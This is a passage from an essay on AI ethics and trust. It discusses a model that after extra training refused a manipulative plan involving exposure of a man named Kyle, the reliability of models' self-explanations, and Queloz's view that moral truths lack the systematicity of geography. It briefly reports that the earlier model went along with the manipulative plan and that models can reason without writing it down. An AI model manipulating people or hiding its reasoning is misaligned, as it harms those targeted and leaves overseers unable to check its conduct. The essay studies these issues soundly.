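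After the extra training, the model refused the same plan, calling it manipulative and a betrayal. This is plainly better. The model mentioned that exposure could destroy Kyle's marriage, but it also wrote at length about its own integrity and whether an AI that did such a thing would deserve trust. Queloz, following Williams, observes that a benevolent person usually thinks "It will comfort him" rather than "Comforting him would be benevolent." Gaita might have noticed how much of the model's explanation was about itself. This focus is a little surprising, because the extra training consisted of advice about users' dilemmas, not the model's own.

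People also cannot assume that a model's explanation describes what produced the act. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. For this reason, researchers increasingly look inside the models as well.

It may not matter to a hospital manager whether the system understands the point of its instructions, as long as it keeps acting as if it did. But this is hard to check, because managers can test the system on falls, bedpans and bed rails but not on every situation it will meet. They trust a good nurse in situations they never tested because they think she understands what the ward is for. They have less reason to expect a system that only imitates this understanding to do well in a situation unlike any in its training.

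### Values that do not form a system

Queloz gives another reason for caution in a 2025 article on whether AI can rely on the systematicity of truth. Truths about the physical world fit together, so a model can use the ones it has learned to fill gaps in its training text and correct mistakes. If it has learned that Leeds is north of London and Edinburgh is north of Leeds, it can work out that Edinburgh is north of London and reject a web page that puts Edinburgh in Kent.

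According to Queloz, truths about values may not fit together in this way. Someone can know a great deal about honesty and kindness without being able to deduce what to tell a dying friend who asks whether his book was any good. If so, a model cannot use what it has learned about some moral questions to correct or extend its answers to others as reliably as it can with geography. Queloz concludes that people should leave less of their practical thinking to such systems.

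Developers already meet conflicts of this kind. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. Written principles may require the model both to help a business succeed and to care about social equity, without ranking the two. Training then gives inconsistent signals, and models resolve the conflict in different ways. In an earlier study, Anthropic counted 3,307 values that Claude models expressed in use, so many such conflicts are possible.

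A utilitarian will say that her principle is meant for cases like this. If the prices matter only for their effect on welfare, business success and equity are not separate values in conflict, and someone can in principle add up what each contributes to welfare. She will also reject Queloz's premise. If the principle of utility is true, all truths about right action follow from it together with facts about welfare, and a model could use it to correct what it had learned from less consistent writers. If Ross is right, there is no such principle, and the model has to rely on something like judgment.

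A developer cannot decide how far to trust a system in unfamiliar moral cases without taking some view about general theories. Suppose a frail man on a hospital ward wants to walk to the window alone. Someone who thinks the decision depends only on welfare might let the system make it once she trusted its figures, but someone who thinks the man's freedom and safety cannot be measured on a common scale would want a nurse to talk to him first, however good the figures were.
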